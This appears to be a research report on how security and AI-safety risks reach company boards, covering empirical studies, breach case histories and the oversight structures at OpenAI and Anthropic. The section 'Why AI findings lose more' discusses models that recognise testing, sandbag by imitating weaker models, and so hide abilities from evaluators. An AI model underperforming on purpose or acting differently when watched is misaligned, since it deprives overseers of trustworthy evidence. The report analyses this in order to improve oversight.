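
The attack ranks below the failed upgrade, although its expected cost is more than six times the upgrade's. It has the same rating as the fire, although its expected cost is 60 times the fire's. Password fraud ranks last, although its expected cost is about seven times the fire's. A committee with time for only one item would discuss the upgrade.

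The errors come from the dividing lines between boxes. Raising the likelihood from 9% to 11% changes the rating, but raising the loss from $51 million to $400 million doesn't. A grid with more boxes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The likelihoods are also estimates, so someone who would rather not discuss the claims server can lower its rating just by arguing that the likelihood is 9% instead of 11%.

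Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when the most severe risks are also the least likely, which is common because organisations work hardest to prevent disasters. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested this with data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Risks in the green boxes differed by a factor of 1,000. But the real data contained no clear case of a larger risk ranking below a smaller one, and they produced one only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real data. They concluded that a matrix can inform a decision but shouldn't drive it.

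Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and argues for abandoning the matrix. It is also uncertain whether matrices are easy to understand, which is their defenders' usual argument for them. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 people and found that a matrix didn't always work better than text.

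The boxes on a risk matrix often cover very unequal ranges, which is part of the difficulty. On the British government's risk register, each step up in likelihood meant a risk about five times more likely, but the levels were numbered 1 to 5. A director who sees a risk move from 3 to 4 might reasonably think it has become a third worse. People understood a matrix better when the numbers on its axes grew at the same rate as the risks.

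### Uncertainty and delay

Uncertainty is easy to cut from a summary because it takes up space and makes the author sound unsure. While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, Boeing engineers studied the possible damage from a foam strike and presented their results to NASA in slides. According to The New York Times (2003), the slides' optimistic conclusion was that the foam had probably done no harm. They also showed that the foam was 640 times as large as anything NASA had tested. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, called the result a "double filtering" because managers were getting summaries of the engineers' reports, and even those had been filtered.

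A board summary can leave out the uncertainty in an AI test result. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all 20 attempts, and the slide for the board reads "not capable." A model with a true success rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 20 times (0.86^20), so the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 14%.

The true rate may well be zero, but if it were 14%, a criminal who could try ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row. These figures rest on two strong assumptions: that the trials are independent and that the test resembles what a criminal would do.

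"No successes in 20 attempts" is only slightly longer than "not capable" and much harder to misread. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators who are unsure give a range, such as 25% to 50%, instead of a single figure, such as 40%, and state how strong the knowledge behind it is. Two findings with the same range might deserve very different responses if one rests on years of data and the other on an afternoon's work.

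*Delay* causes harm between meetings. The boards that Lowry and colleagues studied heard from the CISO once a year, every quarter or, in some cases, every two months. If the insurer's engineers find the flaw a week after a quarterly meeting, the committee won't meet again for nearly 12 weeks. The head of claims wants to wait until the end of the quarter and can do so by letting the argument continue. By the time the committee meets, the company will have run the risk for nearly three months without any director accepting it.

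Reports that show only a single day's status make this worse. If someone patches the server the night before the figures are due, the report shows no problem for the quarter. The directors never learn that the records were exposed for most of it, or that the same thing is likely to happen next quarter.

### Why AI findings lose more

Test results for AI models are hard to interpret even before anyone summarises them. Success at a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right instructions, tools or training to bring it out. Evaluations therefore put a lower limit on what a model can do but no upper limit.

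*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a common observation and gives another reason for it. Evaluators can certify only differences they can perceive, so a model may have abilities they can't recognise. Using another AI model as the evaluator doesn't solve the problem, because that model has its own limits.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide an ability, or act more safely than it would in ordinary use. *What Lies Beyond Perception* notes that researchers have already trained models to imitate a weaker model's results across a range of tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that if a model can underperform on purpose, every statement about its abilities "carries an unmeasurable error." One worked example in the paper deals with this by using safeguards that don't depend on the test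 scores, such as checking the code the model actually writes. That seems sensible, but a board would have to know about the error to see why it was paying for the safeguards.

The paper also proposes testing whether the people who make the decision understand its purpose, its likely effects and the consequences of getting it wrong. In the worked example, the section meant to argue that the decision-maker is competent is still blank.

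*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) stresses that even an accurate score isn't a measure of risk. A model that solves 40% of a set of hacking problems doesn't have a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want, how well the safeguards work and how prepared the victims are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a model tested with restricted access may present different risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools. A statement that the product "passed its safety evaluation" could therefore refer to a version the company no longer plans to sell.

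Capability thresholds turn many test results into a yes or a no, but reaching that answer takes judgement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that no single benchmark can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold of intolerable risk. Someone has to weigh several imperfect tests against each other. OpenAI's statement that it could *not rule out* the Critical level for Astra made this judgement visible. A board paper that said only "below threshold" would hide it, and the directors wouldn't know whether the experts had agreed easily or been evenly divided.

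Directors seem to know that they are told less about AI. IANS, a security research firm, reports in *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* that boards rate CISOs' updates as strong on current cyber risk but weak on emerging threats and AI. It surveyed only 17 directors, so this is weak evidence at best. Lowry, Vance and Vance name AI as an area where similar problems may arise in *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

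Circular governance could easily be worse at a frontier developer. An insurer's board can hire any of dozens of firms to check its patching, but far fewer people outside the leading AI companies can judge whether a new test of a new model is informative, and the developer may have designed both the test and the model.

### The case for leaving things out

Many directors would hate the obvious remedy, which is to send the board more information. Boards may give the CISO as little as 10 to 15 minutes, and several people told Proudfoot and colleagues that directors shouldn't "get into the weeds." One complained about "voluminous" lists of risks that barely changed from year to year and didn't show what to worry about. Another called technical questions "seductive" because they have answers. It is easier to ask why the company chose one supplier over another than to judge whether its whole strategy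 is right.

Too much detail can hide a serious risk from decision-makers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's shuttle programme tracked 5,396 hazards, 4,222 of them in the most critical category. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, which let the shuttle fly anyway, and more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Managers had access to information about the danger of debris striking the shuttle's heat protection, but it was one entry among thousands.

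Directors can also become too involved. Verdantix's 2026 survey *Where Is Cyber Security Heading?* found that companies whose boards had taken over security strategy felt less confident about managing a major incident without outside help. The board's interference may have lowered their confidence, or the board may have stepped in because the company was already struggling. One CISO interviewed by Lowry and colleagues also thought expert directors could take up too much of the security team's time.

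A good CISO filters technical findings heavily, and a board that demands every scan result will probably understand less. More frequent briefings don't guarantee influence. SecurityBrief US's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026) reports that 95% of CISOs regularly update their boards, but only 10% influence financial decisions.

Filtering causes problems when the person doing it has a stake in the outcome or doesn't know which facts would change the directors' minds. Lack of space is rarely a good reason to leave something out. The engineer's note about the claims server was two sentences long and would have fitted on the slide.

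## Does reporting to the board change a company's cyber risk?

If the engineer's warning about the claims server reached the insurer's audit committee intact, the directors might order the patch, or they might thank the CISO and move on. Board papers are private, so researchers can't count how often each happens. Instead, they compare public information about boards, such as whether a board has a technology committee, with the breaches a company discloses. Companies with more board oversight often have more breaches, contrary to what supporters of oversight would expect.

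### What a good test would need

One explanation is reverse causality, meaning that breaches lead companies to add oversight. A company that has just lost its customers' data may well set up a committee or recruit a director who understands computers. Researchers who look at the company a year later will find both the breach and the added oversight.

Detection bias skews the results in the same direction. Suppose two retailers each suffer ten intrusions in a year. One monitors its network well, notices eight and has to disclose four, while the other notices two and discloses one. In a database of disclosed breaches, the retailer with better monitoring looks four times as bad. Company size is another confounder, since large companies tend to have both more committees and more data worth stealing.

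A good test would therefore need some boards to hear more about security for reasons outside their companies' control. It would also need a measure of security that doesn't depend on companies noticing and disclosing their own breaches. A regulator could randomly pick half the companies it oversees, require their CISOs to report to the board every quarter, and compare how quickly the two halves patch serious flaws, which outsiders can often check by scanning.

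No regulator seems to have tested whether reporting to the board changes a company's cyber risk. New York's 2017 rule comes closer than most to such a test, because it forced chief information security officers to report to boards whether or not companies wanted them to. But it also required technical protections such as multi-factor authentication, so researchers couldn't attribute any improvement to the reports alone.

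Breaches are also so rare that a study may find no effect because it is too small to detect a modest one. The largest study of boards and breaches discussed here covered 70,606 company-years (a company-year is one company observed for one year) and recorded about 1.5 breaches per 100 company-years. If better reporting cut that rate by a tenth, researchers would need about 98,000 company-years with better reporting, and as many without it, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it cut the rate by a fifth, they would still need about 23,000 in each group.

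### Committees and breaches

The largest study, Frank's Drexel University doctoral dissertation *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, examined 1,080 confirmed breaches between 2004 and 2021. It looked at technology committees, cybersecurity committees, and directors with backgrounds in technology, cybersecurity, consulting or the Big Four accounting firms. Most of these were associated with *more* breaches, which Frank attributes to reverse causality.

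Frank also used a method that in effect compares each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies. In this comparison, having a cybersecurity committee was associated with significantly fewer breaches. But the method can mislead when companies create committees because of breaches.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance of a breach every year, whatever their boards do. About 20 have a breach in the first year and set up committees in response. There is a 67% chance that none of those 20 has another breach in the second year. If so, the committees will appear to have prevented breaches, even though they had no effect.

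Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, found a similar pattern in breaches reported from 2005 to 2014. Companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year, mostly because of young committees. As a committee became more established, its company became less likely to suffer a breach. This fits reverse causality, since companies may often form a committee in response to a recent breach, but it would also fit if committees took a few years to become useful.

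Having a technology committee may be a poor measure of whether a board oversees cyber risk. *What is the role of the board‐level technology committee?* reviewed 50 committee charters and found that fewer than half covered operational risks, which include breaches. The committees mostly dealt with product strategy, so there is little reason to expect them to affect how quickly a company patches its servers.

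*What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence in favour of board oversight. It covers 307 successful attacks on 224 listed US companies between 2005 and 2017. All the attacks involved personal information, and state laws generally require companies to notify the people affected. Companies therefore had less choice about which attacks to disclose, though they still had to notice them.

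In the raw figures, attacked companies were more likely to have a board risk committee, largely because of financial firms. After the researchers controlled for size, industry, profitability and other differences, companies with a risk committee were less likely to suffer an attack the following year. Reverse causality is less of a worry because committees were recorded for the year before the attack. Board size, the share of outside directors and whether the chief executive also chaired the board did not predict attacks.

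The study can't show whether the committees caused the result. The researchers identified them by the word "risk" in their names, which doesn't show what they discussed. A company whose leaders worry about risk might set up a committee and also spend more on security, and the spending alone could explain the result.

Investors seemed to care about board attention too. An attack cut the average company's share price by 0.84% over three days, relative to what the market's movements would predict. The fall was 4 percentage points larger at companies whose filings contained no sign that the board monitored risk. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Stulz's summary of an earlier draft that covered attacks up to 2014, put that gap at 6 points. The published version, by Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), also reports smaller losses where the board had paid more attention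 to risk before the attack. These results are evidence of how well investors expected a company to recover, but they don't show that the board made an attack less likely.

The evidence that breaches change boards is much stronger. Kamiya and colleagues found that attacked companies increased board oversight of risk, reduced bonuses as a share of the chief executive's pay, and replaced some stock options with restricted shares, which give executives less reason to take risks. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarises research showing that companies with past breaches were more likely to write technology oversight into their audit committee's charter.

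### Directors with technical training, and directors with no time

Most of the security experts interviewed for *Inexpert Supervision* said that effective oversight needs expertise. If they are right, companies with technically trained directors should have fewer breaches.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* examined the share of directors with IT-related degrees at 3,811 listed US companies from 2010 to 2021, when those companies disclosed 428 attacks. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 5.5% to 7.5% fewer incidents of each of three kinds: phishing (tricking staff into revealing information), misconfigured systems and unauthorised access. The study found no significant link with malware or with the total number of attacks.

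These figures sound modest and believable, but they rest on very few directors. People with IT degrees made up 0.1% of the average board. If a typical board has ten members, only about 220 of the 22,106 company-years in the sample had even one such director. Phishing incidents occurred in 0.3% of company-years, so directors who made no difference at all would still have presided over less than one phishing incident between them. Finding none would prove almost nothing. (The study also gives a share of 0.9% for finance and service companies, which is hard to reconcile with the overall average. Even several times as many directors would leave only a handful of expected incidents.)

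The researchers tried to correct for the fact that companies choose their directors. They predicted which companies would appoint an IT-trained director from whether the company's home state had a breach disclosure law and how many such directors worked in the state. But a disclosure law also changes how many breaches companies disclose, which is the outcome the study measures. And according to Kamiya and colleagues, most states had already passed their laws by 2009, before the study's data begin.

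The study's other results are more persuasive about how breaches affect boards. Companies tended to add IT-trained directors in the three years after an attack. Those that did had fewer attacks later, though again the earlier attacks could have been bad luck that didn't recur. The researchers found no sign that IT-trained directors increased technology spending, which they estimated from companies' general overheads. Companies with such directors did use more cybersecurity words in their annual reports. The researchers treat this as a sign of a stronger security culture, but the extra words could just as easily come from a board member editing the report.

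Directors' time might matter as well as their knowledge. In *Too Busy to Monitor?* (2021), Hsu and Wang compared 255 cases in which the news media reported a security incident at a company with 11,387 in which they didn't. Companies with busier directors had more reported incidents. The coefficient was 3.412, so a rise of 0.1 in the measure of busyness was associated with odds of a reported incident about 1.4 times as high.

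It is hard to say what a rise of 0.1 means in practice, because the measure is a network score rather than a count of board seats. A company scores highly if it shares directors with other high-scoring companies. Such companies are often large and famous, so they attract both hackers and journalists. The coefficient was twice as high (6.855) before Hsu and Wang controlled for the number of employees and the make-up of the board, and size may explain some of the remaining effect. Hsu and Wang also admit that they could not find a theoretically sound, strong outside factor that makes directors busier without directly affecting security.

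One of their interviewees, a senior consultant, argued that a busy director who misses a meeting loses the chance to "understand and ask the right questions about security risks." That is plausible, and most directors who oversee cybersecurity have other jobs.

IT expertise may help more in executives than in directors. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found that companies whose chief executives had IT expertise suffered fewer breaches between 2005 and 2017. The same doubts apply, since a technology company is more likely to choose a technical chief executive and to have good security anyway. But a chief executive who understands the flaw in the claims server can order the patch that afternoon, while a director has to wait for a meeting and then persuade someone.

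### A security score from outside

Diligent Institute's *Cybersecurity, audit, and the board* (2024) avoids the problem of relying on disclosed breaches by using security ratings. The ratings come from Bitsight, which scores organisations from 250 to 900 on what it can observe of their systems from outside. The report covers 4,149 companies in seven countries.

| Board structure | Companies | Average rating |
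|---|---|---|
| Specialised committee for risk, cyber or safety | 1,065 | 710 |
| Audit committee only | 2,888 | 710 |
| Neither | 196 | 650 |

Diligent sells software to boards and has a partnership with Bitsight to show directors its ratings, so both companies profit if directors take an interest in ratings. The report also does little to rule out other explanations, because it compares simple averages without adjusting for country, industry or size. The 60-point gap between companies with and without committees is smaller than the 100-point gap between healthcare and communications companies. Almost every large listed US company has an audit committee, so the 196 companies without one are probably concentrated in countries with different rules, such as Japan, where ratings were generally lower.

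The report also assumed, without checking, that the audit committee handled cybersecurity wherever there was no specialised committee. At most, the averages suggest that specialised committees did no better than ordinary audit committees.

One of the report's key findings is that a cybersecurity expert on the board helps only if they sit on the audit or risk committee. Companies with an expert on either committee had an average rating of 700, compared with 580 for those whose expert sat on neither, but the 580 appears to come from just two companies. Across the whole sample, the report found no significant correlation between having an expert on the board and a company's rating.

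Still, ratings are a promising way to study the question. A researcher could follow them month by month at companies that had to start reporting to their boards, and compare them with the ratings of similar companies that didn't.

### What followed the SEC's 2023 rules

The SEC's disclosure rules are hard to use as a test of whether board reporting changes cyber risk. Listed companies couldn't choose whether the rules applied to them, which helps, but the rules took effect for nearly all of them within a few months, leaving few companies to compare with. The rules also changed how companies disclose breaches. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* found that companies became more likely to report a breach to investors on Form 8-K and, as a result, disclosed breaches much faster. A comparison of disclosed breaches before and after 2023 would therefore reflect changes in disclosure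 as well as companies' security.

In their 2026 study *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined the first Item 106 statements from 3,440 companies. The statements added material on board oversight, which accounted for about 20% of their cybersecurity sentences, compared with 1% in the older section on risk factors. Haapamäki called this "not a cosmetic change" in Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*.

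Investors barely reacted to the statements. Haapamäki and Sihvonen checked share prices and trading over three days for 1,204 of the annual reports, leaving out any that came too close to an earnings announcement. Longer or more specific statements made no measurable difference to either. Perhaps investors thought the statements were boilerplate, or already knew what was in them. Analysts also didn't significantly increase their questions about cybersecurity on earnings calls, compared with calls at foreign companies outside the rules. Companies with past breaches or known weaknesses in their IT controls didn't write noticeably better statements than others.

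This weakens the idea that disclosure improves security by letting investors punish companies with poor oversight. Disclosure could still have a benefit inside the company. Industry experts told the researchers that the rule's main value was making companies document their own arrangements.

But boards whose oversight is only symbolic also document their arrangements. According to an article in Harvard Business Review (2026), boards now pay more attention to cyber risk, but their ability to reduce it has "only marginally improved". One reason it gives is that boards mistake regulatory compliance for security.

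### Banks in the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis is a second, and in some ways better, test of whether reporting to the board reduces risk. Bad loans eventually show up in a bank's accounts even if nobody looks for them, so detection bias is a much smaller problem. The crisis also hit most banks at about the same time, so researchers could compare each bank's reporting arrangements before the crisis with how it performed afterward.

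Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large US banking groups on how strong and independent their risk managers were. The score depended on factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better share returns during it.

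*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability in the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance mostly did not predict better performance, just as they did not predict cyberattacks in the study by Kamiya and colleagues.

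Financial expertise on the board may even have hurt banks. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. Those experts may have understood the risks and thought them worth taking for shareholders, or ambitious banks may have been more likely to recruit them. Either way, expertise doesn't make a director cautious, and a director who knows a lot about AI could be the one most eager to release the next model.

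Together, the studies suggest that the person bringing bad news needs independence and standing as well as access to the board. But banks choose their risk managers too. A cautious bank is likely to both lend carefully and pay its chief risk officer well, so the officer's reporting line could be a result of the bank's caution rather than a cause of it. The job also differs from a CISO's. A chief risk officer with enough authority can stop the bank from making a dangerous loan, while a CISO has to defend existing systems against attackers.

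### Equifax, Capital One and Microsoft

Official investigations can show things that statistics can't, such as who knew about a weakness and what the company did afterward.

Hackers stole data on 148 million people from Equifax, a credit reporting company, in 2017. They got in through a website with a known flaw. A patch had been available for two months, and staff had been told to install it within 48 hours, but nobody had patched that system. A misconfigured monitoring device then let encrypted traffic pass without inspection, according to technology publisher Packt's account of a government audit report.

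Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee investigated the Equifax breach for 14 months and judged it "entirely preventable" (House Oversight Committee, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, 2018). They concluded that Equifax could have prevented it by acting on "observable security issues" (Fortune, *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People*, 2018).

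Some of those issues had been visible inside the company for years. In 2015, Equifax's own auditors found more than 8,500 known, unpatched flaws, according to a Senate subcommittee's 2019 report. It is unclear how much of this the directors had heard.

Equifax's reporting line probably didn't help its security. SANS's *The Congressional Report on Equifax Hack* explains that the chief security officer reported to the chief legal officer, outside the technology department, because two people who had since been replaced had clashed about ten years earlier. According to the chief executive's testimony to Congress, the directors heard about the breach more than three weeks after staff discovered it.

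The chief executive and the heads of technology and security left within weeks of the announcement. Equifax had its new CISO report directly to the chief executive and told shareholders that it was strengthening board oversight. A 2019 settlement with federal and state authorities, worth at least $575 million, required the board to certify every year that the company was complying.

The Capital One case suggests that telling the board about a risk may not be enough to get it fixed. In 2019, a hacker took data on about 106 million customers and credit card applicants from the bank's cloud storage. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020. The OCC found that the bank hadn't assessed the risks properly before moving to the cloud. It also found that the bank's internal auditors missed many weaknesses and didn't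 effectively report the ones they found to the audit committee, and that when the auditors did raise concerns, the board failed to hold management accountable for fixing them.

Capital One was a bank, so the 2001 guidelines already entitled its board to a yearly report on security. At least some of the bad news reached the board, but the bank fixed the problems only after a public breach and an order from its regulator, the OCC. The OCC lifted the order in 2022.

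In 2023, hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's email. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and outside experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It urged the chief executive and directors to take charge of changing that culture. The panel concentrated on engineering decisions and culture, and its review contains little about what Microsoft's directors had known.

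Microsoft announced a new security programme in November 2023, after the intrusion but before the review. In May 2024, a month after the review came out, it expanded the programme and tied part of its top executives' pay to security. At chief executive Satya Nadella's request, the board also cut his cash bonus for the year to about $5.2 million, roughly half of what it would otherwise have been, though his total pay still rose to about $79 million. The intrusion seems to have started the changes, and the public criticism probably made them go further.

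Companies may now face less of that kind of outside pressure, because the US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025.

In all three cases, the big changes came after a public failure. But the cases can't show how often reporting to the board works, because investigators write reports about disasters, not about companies that avoided them. If a warning to another credit agency's board prevented a similar breach in 2017, no congressional committee would have spent 14 months investigating it.

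### Why a breach persuades where a report doesn't

In Kamiya and colleagues' model, a company chooses its security spending by weighing the cost of protection against the expected cost of an attack. If an attack would cost *C*, and keeping its yearly probability down to *p* costs *A*/*p*, the total cost is lowest when *p* is the square root of *A*/*C*.

Suppose the insurer's directors believe a breach would cost $40 million, and *A* is $100,000. The best probability of a breach is then 5%, and the company spends $2 million a year to achieve it. If the directors learn that a breach would cost $160 million, the best probability falls to 2.5% and the spending doubles to $4 million. A report to the board changes the company's risk only if it changes the directors' beliefs about the cost of a breach or how well the current protection works.

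A company that already understood its cyber risk would have no reason to change its policies after a cyberattack, unless the attack left it short of money. Hardly any of the attacked companies were short of money, yet they changed their policies. Either their leaders hadn't understood the risk beforehand, or they overreacted to an event fresh in their minds. The first explanation would mean that the reports those boards received before the attack had failed to inform them.

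A company can also learn from another company's breach, which is cheaper than suffering its own. Famous attacks tend to prompt questions from directors, so a CISO who wants money for the claims server may be more likely to get it with one page on the Equifax breach than with another year of patching figures.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The strongest evidence is that breaches affect boards, because several datasets show this and the order of events is clear. The evidence that board oversight reduces breaches is weaker but still worth taking seriously, partly because detection bias and reverse causality would both tend to hide a real benefit. The banking studies are the best reason to think that a reporting line can matter, at least when the person reporting has independence and authority.

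| Claim | Strength | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches lead boards to add oversight | Fairly strong | Several datasets agree, and the oversight comes after the breach |
| Public failures lead companies to change pay, reporting lines and controls | Fairly strong for the changes, weak on whether risk fell | Official records document the changes, but nobody knows what would have happened without them |
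| Banks with strong, independent risk managers lost less in 2008 | Moderate | Researchers measured the arrangements before the losses, but cautious banks may simply have chosen both |
| Investors largely ignored the first Item 106 statements | Moderate | Three different measures agree, but they cover only one year and don't measure security |
| Board risk or cybersecurity committees reduce attacks | Weak | Some careful comparisons favour them, but companies choose their committees |
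| Busy directors make incidents more likely | Weak | The measure of busyness may partly reflect size and fame |
| Directors with technical training reduce breaches | Very weak | Too few such directors, and no significant link with total attacks |
| Board committees raise security ratings | Very weak | Simple averages from companies that sell governance software and ratings |

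## What must frontier AI developers tell their boards?

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves what to tell their directors about safety. Their published frameworks explain who reads test results and who approves a release. A few laws and agreements with state officials now limit these arrangements.

These documents give overseers three different things. A *right to information* lets them demand a report. A *duty to inform* requires someone to send them a report whether or not they ask. A *power to stop* lets them block a release or a training run.

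Ordinary company law already gives boards the right to seek information and the power to act on it. A Delaware director may inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and the board can overrule the chief executive on almost anything. SolarWinds's directors could have asked about passwords at any time and ordered the company to change them. But nobody seems to have told them about the password "solarwinds123", and only a duty to inform the board helps with problems that directors haven't thought of.

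When the overseers aren't the company's own board, their right to information and power to stop need to be explicit. At OpenAI the overseers are a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, and at Anthropic they include a separate trust.

| | Right to information | Duty to inform | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Can require reports from executives | The company must give its chair whatever the for-profit's board gets on safety | Can halt a release |
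| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can ask for an outside review of a risk report | The company must brief it regularly | Can refuse to approve some risk reports, and can generally replace most of the directors |
| California's SB 53 | None | Certain employees' warnings must go to directors every quarter | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Overseers should have access to the information they need | Someone must give the overseers assurance about the company's risk management | None |

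### OpenAI's route to the committee

A worrying test result at OpenAI goes first to the Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for a year at a time. The group's chair settles any disagreement about what to recommend, but the chief executive or delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so executives can also decide without it.

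The SSC has "visibility into processes" under the framework. It can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework doesn't say which findings executives must send to the committee, or how quickly. Suppose the advisory group's members disagreed sharply about a model, the chair sided with the optimists, and the chief executive approved the release. The SSC would be entitled to learn all of this, but it might have to ask. It would at least find something to read, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. (Employees can ask for a summary too, with limits for very sensitive information.)

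OpenAI has filled part of this gap with public promises. In *An update on our safety & security practices*, from September 2024, the company made the SSC an independent board committee and said that executives would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee could also delay a release until the company had addressed any safety concerns, a power that OpenAI (2025) restated in an update for an AI summit in Paris. A company can easily withdraw a promise like this, but two attorneys general have since made some of OpenAI's promises much harder to withdraw.

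### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm later. In 2025 it wanted to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October, includes these terms:

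- The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. A contract gives it an effective right of approval over what the for-profit does on safety and security.
- The SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not the for-profit's, but may attend all the for-profit's board and committee meetings. The chair also receives the information that the for-profit's directors regularly get, and anything else they get about AI safety and security.
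- On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly identical conditions.

The first term matters because thresholds cover only the dangers a company has anticipated. OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. If a model passed every test for these dangers but did something alarming that the tests didn't cover, the committee could still refuse to release it.

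A weakness of the chair's right to information is that it depends on what the for-profit's board hears. Executives must tell the chair about any finding they share with that board, but they don't appear to break this term if they tell neither.

The mission-only rule is stricter than anything most directors face, but it still leaves room for commercial arguments. A director who wanted to release a risky model could argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. The rule allows both arguments because they are about the mission, and it excludes only profit as a goal in itself. The rule also binds directors, while under the Preparedness Framework an executive makes the decision first.

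Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners critical of the company. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director, besides the SSC's chair, who would serve only the nonprofit. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline.

Christiano also joined the SSC, whose chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning. The committee therefore has expertise that hardly any insurer's audit committee could match. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level.

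Expert directors still need time and help. Not For Private Gain, written shortly before Christiano's appointment, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit, although it had hired people to give away money. The agreement partly remedies this by letting the nonprofit use the for-profit's employees and technology free of charge. The nonprofit's board has the last word if the two sides disagree about what it reasonably needs. But staff borrowed from the for-profit would presumably go back to working for the executives whose decisions they had been checking.

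Outsiders also can't tell how far the committee's approval right extends. The campaign Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". The agreement refers to processes for both developing and deploying models, which suggests that the committee could have a say over training runs as well as launches. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and the campaign wants it to confirm that the committee would keep its rights after the listing.

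Even so, the agreement is a much stronger commitment than a blog post. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

### The Irish board

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new framework, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the most serious risks "for EU purposes" because the subsidiary is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. Material changes to the new framework go to both the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the Irish board.

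Two boards therefore oversee the same models. The framework doesn't specify who sits on the Irish board or what happens if the two disagree. A subsidiary's directors are often employees of the parent company, who would find it hard to reject a model their bosses had approved.

The framework is even less specific about the board's role in incidents. Staff assess an incident's severity, notify "appropriate internal teams", investigate, and decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The framework does not mention the board at any of these steps. OpenAI's internal response plan may well be more detailed, but nothing in the public version requires the company to tell its directors about an escaped AI agent before reporting it to a government.

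### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic's rules have changed more than OpenAI's. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy decided whether a model was safe to deploy. They had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report on the model's abilities, and any feedback from experts before going ahead, when directors could still respond.

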